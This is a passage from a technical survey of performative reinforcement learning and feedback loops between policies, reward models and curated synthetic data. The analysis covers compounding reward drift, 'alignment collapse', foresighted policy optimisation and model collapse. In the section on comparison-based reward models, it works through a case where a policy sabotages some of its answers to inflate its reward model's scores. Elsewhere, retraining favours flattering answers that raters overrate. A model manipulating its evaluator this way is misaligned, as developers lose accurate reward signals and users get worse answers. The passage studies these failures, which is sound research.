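Mandal and colleagues also ran experiments, with far weaker penalties than the theorem requires. One agent steered a figure through a grid towards a goal, and other agents could override its moves at a small cost. The first agent retrained repeatedly while the others adjusted to its latest policy. With λ = 1, the loop converged when the others adjusted smoothly but not when they switched abruptly between actions. With a fixed, smooth response, it converged only if λ was large enough. So the penalty matters in practice, but the theorem does not accurately predict how large it needs to be.

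### Environments that change gradually

Users rarely adapt to a new policy all at once. Rank and colleagues let the next environment depend on both the policy and the previous environment, as when a fixed share of users adjusts in each round. They assume the influence of the previous environment is multiplied by a factor below one each round. Under this assumption, if the developers leave one policy in place, the environment settles into the same state wherever it started.

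They compare three schedules. If the developers retrain in every round, the penalty the theorem requires does not fall even when the policy hardly affects the environment. If they wait several rounds and then train on the latest data, the required penalty falls in proportion to the policy's influence. The wait can be long, though. When 90% of a difference between environments survives each round, every tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 22 more rounds. The third schedule also waits, but trains on data from all the rounds since the last update, with more from the later ones. In simulations on a similar grid, the third schedule settled fastest, and all three ended with similar rewards.

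The proofs use the 2023 limit on prices, so the objection about transitions that react strongly also applies to them. The assumption of fading influence also excludes permanent effects, such as an early policy driving some users away for good.

### Many states and limited data

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless for large problems. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state-action pair by D known features and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. If only the rewards react, the penalty λ must exceed roughly 3 times their sensitivity divided by √κ, where κ measures how well the features distinguish occupancy measures. For a tabular problem with 10 states, 4 actions and κ = 1, the paper's formula requires λ to exceed 3.1 times the reward sensitivity plus about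 560 times the transition sensitivity. It also requires the transition sensitivity to stay below about 0.00009, however large λ is. The example with the two rooms shows the need for such a cap.

With finite data, the theorem also requires coverage, meaning that the deployed policy must produce enough data about the actions that would be best in the new environment. Suppose that the earlier praise example has one feature for answers with praise and one for answers without, and that the best policy never praises. The coverage constant B is then 4 if half of the deployed policy's answers contain praise, but 2,500 if 98% do. The required number of samples grows with B² and D⁵, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16, but it doesn't depend on the number of states. The features must also be known in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own and changes them during training.

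### Looking for the optimal policy

Retraining finds stable policies at best, whereas Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy with the highest reward in the environment it creates. Their method makes small random changes to the current policy, deploys each variant, and measures its reward after the environment has reacted. The differences in reward indicate how to improve the policy. Because they already include the effect of the reaction, the developers don't need a model of the environment.

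Chen and Huang prove that this reaches the optimum of a penalised objective, with a bonus for randomness in place of the squared penalty. They assume that the environment reacts smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the bonus is strong enough to outweigh the reaction. For 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, its weight must be at least 80,000 times the reward sensitivity, even if the policy visits all states equally often and rewards react linearly. If the transition sensitivity exceeds about 7 in 10 million, no weight is large enough. (These sensitivities refer to changes in the policy, not in the occupancy measure.)

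The number of evaluations also grows roughly as the fourth power of the desired accuracy, so ten times the accuracy requires 10,000 times as many evaluations. For a retrained evaluator, each evaluation would require collecting new labels and training another reward model.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a change in the policy affects rewards and transitions, instead of trying out random variants. This requires a model of how the environment reacts. The method is guaranteed to come within 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, plus a small error, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 that is a gap of 10, while the total discounted reward can range from −10 to 10 if single rewards lie between −1 and 1. The experiments are better evidence for the method, which earned clearly more reward than two retraining methods that aim for stability.

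### Mixing policies from many rounds

Farina and Perdomo showed that in supervised learning, a random mixture of models from many rounds can be stable however the data react. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that this is only partly true for policies. A mixture of policies can always reach local stability, a first-order condition under which small changes to the policy bring no gain, though a large change still may.

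In Mandal's example, a policy chooses between two actions at each step of a chain. One action is safe and the other sometimes ends the run, and the environment sets which is which to be worse for the deployed policy. With ten steps and a 20% risk from the unsafe action, a policy that picks evenly survives 35% of the time. Changing its choice at one step doesn't improve its survival rate on average, because each action is safe half the time. But a policy that chose the same action at all ten steps would survive 55% of the time on average over the same environments, because that action is safe at every step in half of them.

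For stability against large changes, Mandal has to limit how far the transitions can move. If they stay within a distance τ of a fixed reference, the remaining gap is at most γτ/(1 − γ)³, or 900τ with γ = 0.9. The rewards may react in any way, even with sudden jumps. If the transitions don't react, τ is zero and the gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

### A reward model as the environment

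When a chat assistant writes one answer to each prompt, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a transition adds that token to the text. The policy can't change how tokens are added, so only the rewards react to it. Developers train V_{k+1} on answers from π_k, and the scores from V_{k+1} are the rewards for π_{k+1}. This matches Mandal and colleagues' framework exactly if V_{k+1} depends only on π_k and the developers find the best policy in every round. In a longer conversation, the transitions also include the user's replies, and users may well react to the policy.

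The bounds in the millions are therefore irrelevant for single answers. With the squared penalty, λ only has to exceed ε_r. The KL penalty gives a similar condition if it is measured from π_0 in every round. The earlier bound on how far a change in scores can move the policy then implies that the loop is a contraction if shifting a share q of the answers changes every score by less than 2βq.

If every round measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead, the update for whole answers is the one Mandal uses for large changes, π_{t+1} ∝ π_t e^{ηQ}, with Q as the score and η = 1/β. For scores between 0 and 1, the theorem then applies to a mixture that picks at random among the policies from all rounds. With two possible answers, 50 rounds and β = 3, the best fixed policy would beat this mixture by at most 0.08 on average. With β = 0.5, that upper bound never falls below 0.25, however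 many rounds are run.

A real language model can write far more answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can write about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens each. If training started from random text, Mandal's bound would guarantee a gap below 0.1 only after about 54,000 rounds. A pretrained model starts with a much better policy, but developers still see only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, and a small change in its training data could change those scores a lot. None of these papers measures ε_r for a neural reward model. The convergence theorems also assume that developers can find the best response, but training a neural policy may stop well short of it.

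Reward models also differ in how much they depend on earlier rounds. The effect of old comparisons fades, roughly as Rank and colleagues assume, if new ones always make up the same share of the training data. If the developers keep every comparison, that effect fades more slowly with each round, so no single decay factor below one applies to all rounds.

The most important difference is what a change in reward means. When a recommender system changes its users' tastes, the new rewards reflect what those users now choose, but when a policy changes its reward model, the scores may change while true utility stays the same. Searching for the performatively optimal policy could widen the gap between scores and true utility, because a policy would also gain from answers that train the next reward model to give inflated scores.

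## How a policy shapes its next reward model

Ordinary RLHF trains the policy as if the reward model's scores were fixed, even when developers will soon retrain the reward model on the policy's new answers. Gauthier and colleagues find that accounting for this retraining adds a term to the policy's reward. They argue that the term steers the policy away from answers that the reward model overrates, and that repeated RLHF goes wrong because standard methods leave it out.

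### A game with a leader and a follower

The analysis borrows the Stackelberg game from economics, in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes its best reply. The policy leads and the reward model follows. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and V_φ(x, y) the score of answer y to prompt x. The two models have different objectives:

J(θ, φ) = average V_φ score of the policy's answers − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_0)

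L(θ, φ) = average error of V_φ on the policy's answers + a penalty on large parameters.

The policy, with parameters θ, maximises J, and the reward model, with parameters φ, minimises L. For each policy, retraining picks the reward model parameters φ*(θ) with the lowest L. The policy's full objective is therefore F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), which uses scores from a reward model trained on the policy's own answers.

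Suppose an assistant's answers differ only in length. An answer of y hundred words has true utility U(y) = 4y − y², so 200 words is the ideal length and a 400-word answer is as useless as no answer. The reward model can learn only one number, w, the points it awards per hundred words. Raters report true utility exactly, and the developers retrain the reward model after every small change to the policy. If all current answers are y hundred words long, retraining gives w = U(y)/y = 4 − y, which scores those answers correctly.

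Ordinary training holds w fixed, so an extra hundred words appears to add 4 − y points. Because this is positive below 400 words, the policy keeps lengthening its answers until they reach that length, where their true utility is 0. At 300 words, for instance, w is 1, so lengthening answers to 320 words raises their score from 3 to 3.2. Once the developers retrain the reward model, the same 320-word answers score 2.56. This is compounding drift because every update raises the score from the reward model in use at the time, and it happens even with perfect labels.

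After retraining, though, the score always equals 4y − y². Training on F follows the slope of that curve, 4 − 2y, and stops at 200 words.

### The steering term

The chain rule splits the slope of F into two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The part ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient. The rest, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering gradient, is the change in the policy's average score that comes from the change in the reward model. In the length example, w falls by one point for every extra hundred words, which lowers the score of an answer of length y by y points. Adding −y to the ordinary policy gradient, 4 − y, gives 4 − 2y.

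The general formula for dφ*/dθ comes from the fact that retraining leaves L with zero slope in φ. The slope must be zero again after a small change in θ and another retraining. Differentiating this condition gives

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂φ∂θ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ. This step needs strong convexity, the bowl shape that the convergence theorem for retraining also assumed. It guarantees that H has an inverse and that the reward model has only one best reply.

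Influence functions, a tool from statistics, make the formula easier to interpret. They describe how a model's parameters would move if one training example counted for slightly more and the model were refitted. For an answer y, the influence is

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(x, y),

where ℓ is the reward model's error on that answer. The gradient gives the direction in which the answer pulls the parameters, and H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists.

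With this tool, training on F turns out to be ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward for each answer:

effective reward = V_φ*(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

Here ḡ is the gradient of the score with respect to φ, averaged over the policy's answers. The added term measures how much the average score of the policy's answers would rise if this one answer were given slightly more weight in retraining.

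### Alignment collapse

Standard RLHF omits the added term. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse". In their account, the score of an answer is its true utility plus an error. A policy update can raise the score by increasing either one, and training rewards both equally, so the policy shifts towards answers with large positive errors. Many of these answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The developers then retrain the reward model on them, and the cycle repeats.

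The paper mostly describes retraining as making the errors stronger, but an appendix allows that retraining may correct them too late, after the policy has moved on to other overrated answers. If the labels are accurate, the appendix is probably closer to the truth. In the length example, each retraining fixes the score of the current answers, but slightly longer answers are still overrated.

The theory also mostly excludes errors caused by missing data, because it assumes that the policy gives every possible answer some probability and that the reward model trains on unlimited data. Under these assumptions, a fully flexible reward model would be right about every answer, apart from the small effect of the penalty on its parameters. The steering term would vanish, and ordinary training would do no harm. So within the theory, alignment collapse requires a reward model too simple to represent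 true utility.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that, with a linear reward model and a utility with a single peak, the loop overshoots the best action it could reach and settles on a worse one. In each round, the policy takes the best action according to the current reward model, and the reward model takes one training step towards the true utility of that action. All the actions lie on a line fixed by the reward model's initial weights, and the loop settles beyond the best point on that line. With the settings of the paper's simulation, true utility would settle at about 5 out of 10 even if the initial weights pointed exactly at the ideal action. The reward model scores the final action almost exactly right, so neither model changes any further.

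Ordinary training stops where its own gradient is zero, even if the steering gradient is nonzero there. In the length example, training stops at 400 words, where the steering gradient is −4. The paper suggests that developers could monitor this leftover gradient as a warning sign.

### Why foresight would correct errors

The result could have been the opposite, because a policy rewarded for its effect on the reward model could learn to make that model more lenient. The paper notes that an answer earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model towards overrating that answer.

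The squared-error case shows when this happens. If ℓ = ½(V − U)², the added term is

−(V − U) × ḡᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_φ V(x, y).

For an overrated answer, V − U is positive. The other factor is positive if a correction that lowers this answer's score also lowers the policy's average score. The added term is then negative, so the overrated answer loses reward. An underrated answer gains reward for the same reason.

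Suppose the assistant's answers vary slightly around 300 words, so w is about 1. A 310-word answer scores 3.10 but is worth 2.79, and its added term of about −0.32 lowers its effective reward to 2.78. A 290-word answer scores 2.90 but is worth 3.19, and its added term raises its effective reward to 3.18. Ordinary training favours the longer answer, while training on the effective reward favours the shorter one.

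There is also a more general reason. Suppose that the reward model can add any constant to all its scores, without a penalty. Under squared error, the best constant makes its errors on the policy's answers average to zero. After retraining, the average score therefore equals the average true utility, and

F(θ) = average U of the policy's answers − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_0).

Manipulating this reward model can't help a policy, because the only way to raise the average score after retraining is to raise true utility. This applies no matter how crude the reward model is.

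The argument depends on accurate labels. If raters give answers an undeserved point for praise, their ratings replace U in the calculation, and training on F favours praise. It would also favour any other answer that misleads the raters. Foresight protects only against errors that retraining would expose, so it does not help with mistakes that the raters share.

Retraining can also fail with truthful labels if the reward model learns from comparisons, as most do. Suppose that raters compare each of the policy's answers with one from a fixed reference set. The reference answers all have true utility 0, half of them contain praise, and the reward model can detect only praise. If the policy's answers all contain praise and have true utility 0.2, they win 55% of their comparisons. The retrained reward model then values praise at 0.2 points. Because half the reference answers also contain praise,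 it scores the policy's answers only 0.1 points higher on average, which is half the true difference.

If the policy now makes 10% of its answers terrible, with a true utility of −10, and omits praise from only those, they lose almost every comparison, and the reward model attributes the losses to the missing praise. The value of praise rises to 0.38 points and the policy's average lead to 0.15, while its average true utility falls from 0.2 to −0.8. With a weak KL penalty, training on F would favour this sabotage. The reward model overrates the terrible answers, but their added term is positive because correcting the model on them raises the scores of the other answers.

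The paper's assumptions allow this case. Gauthier and colleagues correctly extend their formula for the effective reward to comparisons, but their description of a foresighted policy as naturally self-correcting is too strong. This trick would not work on a reward model that could identify terrible answers, so the danger again comes from the reward model's limited capacity.

### Foresighted policy optimisation in simulations

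Inverting H is impractical for a large reward model. Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), the paper's proposed remedy, therefore uses a simplified correction. It replaces H with the identity matrix and counts only an answer's effect on its own score, which for squared error gives

−γ (V − U) ‖∇_φ V‖²,

where γ sets the strength. This removes the incentive for sabotage in the example above, because FPO ignores what an answer does to the scores of other answers. In this respect the approximation is safer than the exact theory.

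But the formula contains U, which developers don't have. With a = γ‖∇_φ V‖², the corrected reward is

(1 − a)V + aU,

so this version of FPO simply mixes true utility into the reward. One simulation used a linear reward model and 50-dimensional actions, of which only three dimensions affected true utility. At the ideal action a is 1.2, which means that the policy there trains on 1.2U − 0.2V. Standard training drifted into the 47 irrelevant dimensions, while FPO ended close to the ideal action. Given how much U contributes to the reward, FPO's success is hardly surprising.

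The main simulation had ten-dimensional actions and a bell-shaped true utility that peaked at 10. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trained on the latest 50 actions, five of them new. Standard training and FPO both moved towards the peak at first. Standard training later drifted away from it, while FPO, which again had access to U, converged to it. Results were similar across five random seeds.

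Two further tests are more informative because they changed only standard training and added no correction. The collapse largely disappeared when the reward model had 256 units per layer, and also when the small reward model continued to train on every action since the start. Enlarging the buffer from 1 to 500 recent actions did not reliably help. So leaving out the steering term is not enough to cause collapse, and developers may be able to avoid collapse by using a larger reward model or continuing to train on all their old data.

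Gauthier and colleagues also checked strong convexity in this simulation and found that it failed at all 81 points they examined. They then compared the simplified correction with one that used the inverse of H. The two pushed the policy in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. This supports the simplification but doesn't validate the theory, because without strong convexity the inverse of H need not predict how the reward model would change after retraining. The two corrections could therefore agree and both be wrong.

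### The experiment with a language model

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. Standard training picked the highest-scoring answer and trained the policy to make it more likely. FPO added its correction to the scores before picking. A frozen copy of the starting model wrote a reference answer and supplied the "true" preference between that answer and the chosen one. The reward model trained on that preference.

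One version of FPO used the true preferences in its correction. Another, called lookahead, estimated the reward model's errors from the model's latest update. If the update reduced an answer's lead over the reference answer, the reward model had probably overrated that answer. The estimate had the right sign for 93% of candidate answers, and the correction changed the chosen answer in 45% of rounds.

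After training, each model answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers in pairs without seeing which model wrote them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins among decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
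| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The advantage of the version with true preferences is far too large to be explained by chance in the judging, but the comparison is not quite fair. In each round, FPO used the true preferences for all eight candidates to decide which to pick, while standard training used only the true preference for the answer it had already picked. Some of FPO's advantage may come from this extra information, and a fairer test would give standard training all eight true preferences too.

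Developers could use the lookahead version in practice, since it doesn't need true preferences to pick an answer. But its advantage is much less certain, because a two-sided test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, and all the results come from a single training run per method. An earlier version of the paper tested a cruder correction, which penalised answers whose scores were sensitive to retraining, regardless of whether the reward model overrated or underrated them. It won 140 comparisons and lost 135, so the direction of the error seems to matter.

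The "true" preferences are also a strange stand-in for human judgement. The frozen model rated an answer by how likely the starting model would have been to write it, whether or not it was correct. FPO may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as an explicit KL penalty would, and the run didn't have one. Without a comparison to the untrained model, the experiment can't test this or show whether standard training made the policy worse. It compared only the three trained models with each other, and all three scored about 49% on a general knowledge test.

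Some of FPO's wins may also reflect caution. The judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements, and the version with true preferences sometimes declined to answer. When asked what share of the brain people use, it said it couldn't provide that information, while standard training produced the false answer 2%. But it also failed to name the United Arab Emirates when asked to complete the name of a Gulf state beginning with "United".

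The experiment was tiny. It ran on a laptop in about ten hours, and both models updated only once every four rounds, for 125 updates each. Developers of a real system would normally retrain most or all of the reward model, but here only its final layer changed, on top of a frozen network. This makes the reward model's loss convex, which suits the theory, but it also limits what the model can learn, and limited capacity made collapse likely in the simulation.

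### Other orders of play

STA-RLHF, a 2024 method described in the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), made the policy the leader before Gauthier and colleagues did. It uses nested updates to search for the equilibrium but does not derive the effective reward.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order, making the reward model the leader and the policy the follower, which becomes optimal for the given reward. The reward model is trained to predict human preferences between behaviours of that optimal policy. Its gradient also has an extra term, which here describes how a change in the reward would change the policy and therefore the data. The policy trains as usual. The uniqueness assumption now applies to the policy, since each reward must have a single optimal policy. On simulated robot tasks, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than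 earlier ones.

Putting the reward model first creates its own incentive problem, because the model's objective is then performative optimality, which favours answers that are easy to rank. Even a perfect reward model has an average log loss of 0.69 on pairs of equally good answers, compared with 0.37 on pairs that are two points apart. A reward model could therefore achieve a lower loss by leading the policy to write a mixture of good and bad answers than by leading it to write uniformly good ones.

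Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, start from the same order and then remove one of the levels. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt:

V(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_0(y | x)] + constant.

Substituting this into the reward model's objective leaves a single objective for the policy, with no matrix to invert. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the first convergence guarantees for this objective. The incentive problem remains because the policy still gains from writing pairs whose preferences are easy to predict. Ding and colleagues also propose a version that needs no outside labels after the initial dataset, but that version gives up the truthful labels that made foresight safe in the squared-error case.

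*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) handles the two levels by adding a penalty whenever the follower's reply isn't optimal. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies. One writes an answer, and the other sees it and tries to write a better one. The game therefore has no reward model for either policy to steer.

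The order of play also affects how fast each model should learn and which data it should use. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies a policy and a learned model of its environment, recommends that the follower learn quickly and the leader slowly. The main simulation of Gauthier and colleagues did roughly the reverse, with 15 policy steps between reward model updates. Standard training may therefore have failed there partly because the reward model lagged behind, a lag that the theory does not cover.

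*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) compares letting the policy lead with letting the reward model lead, for agents that learn from demonstrations. When the policy leads, the reward model trains almost to convergence on data from the current policy alone, whereas a reward model that leads changes cautiously and trains on the whole history of data. Keeping the whole history was also one of the two changes that fixed standard training in the simulation, even though the policy still led and its training still ignored the steering term.

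## Models retrained on selected outputs of earlier models

Developers can also train models without reinforcement learning. People or a program pick the best outputs of one model, and the next model is trained to imitate them. Some of this happens by accident. Image generators such as Midjourney show four pictures per prompt, users pick one to enlarge, and their picks end up in datasets for later models. Researchers call such loops "self-consuming" and the selection step "curation".

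Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give each output x a fixed score r(x). A user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r. The next model is assumed to reproduce the distribution of the picks exactly. If K is large, then

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r over the outputs of p_t).

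This is the exponential tilt from RLHF, with β = 1 and the KL penalty measured from the latest model. The tilts multiply, so t rounds of selection are equivalent to one round of RLHF with β = 1/t.

Suppose an assistant writes terse, full and flattering answers equally often. The answers' true utilities are 0, 1 and 0.3, but users give them scores r of 0, 0.69 and 1.39. Each round of retraining multiplies each type's share by e^r, which is about 1, 2 and 4, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

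| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 33% | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| Full | 33% | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| Flattering | 33% | 57% | 76% | 88% |
| Average score | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| Average true utility | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Chance that two answers differ in type | 67% | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The average score rises every time, so every model would pass a check based on the same scores. True utility rises once and then falls towards 0.3. A fixed evaluator with a fixed error is therefore enough to cause compounding drift.

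Choosing between only two answers slows this down, so flattering answers reach 65% after three rounds instead of 88%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r grows in each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the maximum of e^r. Progress therefore depends on variation in the outputs' scores, which selection eventually removes, although the variation first rises if the favourite starts out rare. In the end only the top-scoring outputs remain, in the same relative proportions as in the first model.

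Another experiment used small photographs from ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them, selected using a score. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal, presumably because some classes are easier for the classifier to recognise.

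### An imperfect filter

Selection can also add information that the model lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study linear regression with a verifier that accepts a generated data point only if it lies close enough to the verifier's own prediction. They prove that repeated filtering and retraining can contract the model's estimate towards the verifier's, provided that the amount of accepted data grows from round to round. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the estimate that the model converges to.

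A biased verifier can help at first and do harm later. The early gain comes from removing noise that the first model picked up from a small dataset. Once that noise is gone, further rounds only add more of the verifier's bias.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, a generator was trained on 500 real images, then retrained 40 times on the 10% of its own output that a verifier rated best. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached an error score of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on those 60,000 images directly. Weaker verifiers produced smaller gains or none. The generator improved because the verifier had been trained on far more real data than it had. The same is true of a policy whose evaluator is trained on good outside labels.

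### Replacing old data or keeping it

Without selection, nothing pulls the model in a particular direction, but sampling errors build up. A phrase that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 phrases. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample will never write it again. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, though they disagree on its definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including unbounded error, shrinking variety and the loss of rare data.

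Whether the developers keep their old data makes a large difference. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare the two options in linear regression. If C is the first model's expected error, the error of the nth model is

- C × n if each generated dataset replaces the previous data
- C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the developers keep the real data and add each generated dataset to it.

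The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63.

When developers add each round's outputs to a pool and train on all of it, the error stays bounded because the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the pool. Its noise therefore moves the model only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the benefit, because the error still grows without limit, roughly like log n, if developers instead generate an ever larger dataset from the latest model and discard everything else.

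Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Test loss rose when new data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. In image models, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) finds a similar contrast in identifying which variables matter. The signal shrinks to zero when new data replaces the old, but approaches a positive limit when data accumulates.

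According to *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), the error under accumulation eventually rises in every round, though it stays bounded, and accumulation brings no extra benefit if each new dataset is larger than the last. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think that accumulation only delays collapse. Part of this dispute is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a graph in which the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said it wasn't collapse because the error had stopped rising.

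The bound of π²/6 also assumes that nobody selects the outputs. In the example with the three types of answer, suppose the developers keep all their data and add an equal-sized batch of selected answers each round. The share of full answers then falls roughly as 1/√t instead of halving each round, so flattering answers still take over, but more slowly.

A constant share of real data stops the drift, much as in Hardt's calculation for mixtures of real and generated text. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if users choose among K outputs, the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the real data as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set, or less than a quarter when users choose among four pictures. In their photograph experiment, training on a mixture with one third selected images kept the classes roughly equal while the average score still rose. But *Self-Consuming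 Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect a model from people who select outputs maliciously.

### Selection by an owner and the public

Different people may want different outputs. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model a company that selects outputs for training and a public that then selects among the new model's outputs, which go into the next dataset. Both have fixed preferences, each model fits its data exactly, and the original data become a negligible share of the total. The paper derives three outcomes:

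- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those survive.
- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's survive, narrowed down to those that the public likes best.

The last result looks wrong, because the outputs with the highest total score should win. With many candidates per choice, the owner multiplies each output's share by e^(r_O) and the public multiplies it by e^(r_P), where r_O and r_P are their scores for that output. A full cycle therefore multiplies the share by e^(r_O + r_P), whoever goes first. Suppose the owner scores three outputs 1, 0 and 0.9, while the public scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. Starting from equal shares, the third output grows to 53%, 71% and 85% over three cycles, and the owner's favourite eventually disappears.

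The paper's experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, doesn't settle the question because the paper reports the owner's preference inconsistently. The public preferred texts of five or six words, and the texts ended up at about four. The owner preferred one to three words according to the description of the set-up, which would make four a compromise, but three to four according to the results, which would put four within the owner's range.

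The paper's best-known result is an impossibility theorem. If the owner and the public have different favourites, the loop can't simultaneously preserve the favourites of both, give both equal influence, and reach the same outcome from every starting model. The theorem holds despite the objection, because two outputs can both last only if they tie for the highest total score, and tied outputs keep their starting proportions, so the outcome depends on the starting model.

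The abstract extends the theorem to every recursive mechanism with Bradley–Terry choices, which is too broad. In a later paper, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), one of two preferences governs each choice at random, the first with probability q. The two tilts are then averaged instead of multiplied:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) [q e^{r₁(x)}/Z₁ + (1 − q) e^{r₂(x)}/Z₂],

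where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^{r₁} and e^{r₂}. A rare output gains a lot whenever its supporters choose, because it has few rivals that they like. If there are two outputs, each preference favours its own by two points and q is one half, an output that starts at 10% rises to 23%, 37% and 44% and approaches 50%. Both favourites survive, both preferences have equal influence, and the starting shares don't matter.

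This protection is weaker for minorities. In the same example, if a preference decides only 10% of choices, the output it rates highest survives only if it leads by more than 2.2 points under that preference. The protection also depends on having many candidates. If every choice is between two outputs, as in most RLHF datasets, the majority's favourite always takes over, however strong the minority's preference is.

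### Models that train on each other's outputs

Curation can also backfire when models exchange data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that two such models converge if each training set contains enough real data. It then examines how the first model's final quality changes when its developers add more curated data.

In the paper's example, which has a caption model and an image model, curating the captions lowers the caption model's own score. The arithmetic is correct, but the example breaks the paper's convergence condition. The two models are coupled so strongly that any deviation from the stable point grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time it passes through both, so retraining would never reach that point.

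The effect can also occur in a loop that converges. Suppose curation makes each round's captions one point more accurate but one point less detailed. The image model carries half of any loss of detail into the next captions, and each point of lost detail also lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. The loss of detail grows from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2 points. The net change in accuracy therefore approaches 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 points relative to a loop without curation.

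Zhang and colleagues also trained two image generators, one on data curated for warm colours and the other on data curated for cool ones. Extra curated data helped the warm model when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered its score when the share was larger. The drop is less surprising than the caption example, because some of the added images came from a model being trained towards the opposite colours.

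### When preferences follow the outputs

These results all assume that the people selecting outputs have fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. A vector w_t describes which features users like, and after each round it moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

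If the model trains only on selected outputs, a style with a small initial lead can take over almost completely. Suppose there are two styles with no features in common, users adapt fully in every round (β = 1), and a strength factor τ = 5 multiplies the styles' scores. A style that starts with 55% of the outputs then grows to 67%, 92% and 99.9% over the next three rounds. If it starts at 45%, the other style grows by the same steps. Wei and colleagues prove that any output with distinct features can take over in this way if both it and the preference for it start far enough ahead.

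With enough real data, training reaches the same outcome from any starting point, but for τ = 5 the theorem requires selected outputs to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. In the experiments, a far larger share was still safe. With 10% selected images, runs that started with a preference for airplanes and runs that started with a preference for cats both stayed close to equal shares of all ten classes. With only selected images, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred them, and cats took over when users initially preferred cats. Because β was 0.01 in these runs, preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the outputs, so the takeover was mostly caused by the initial preference. Runs with other values of β also ended in a takeover.

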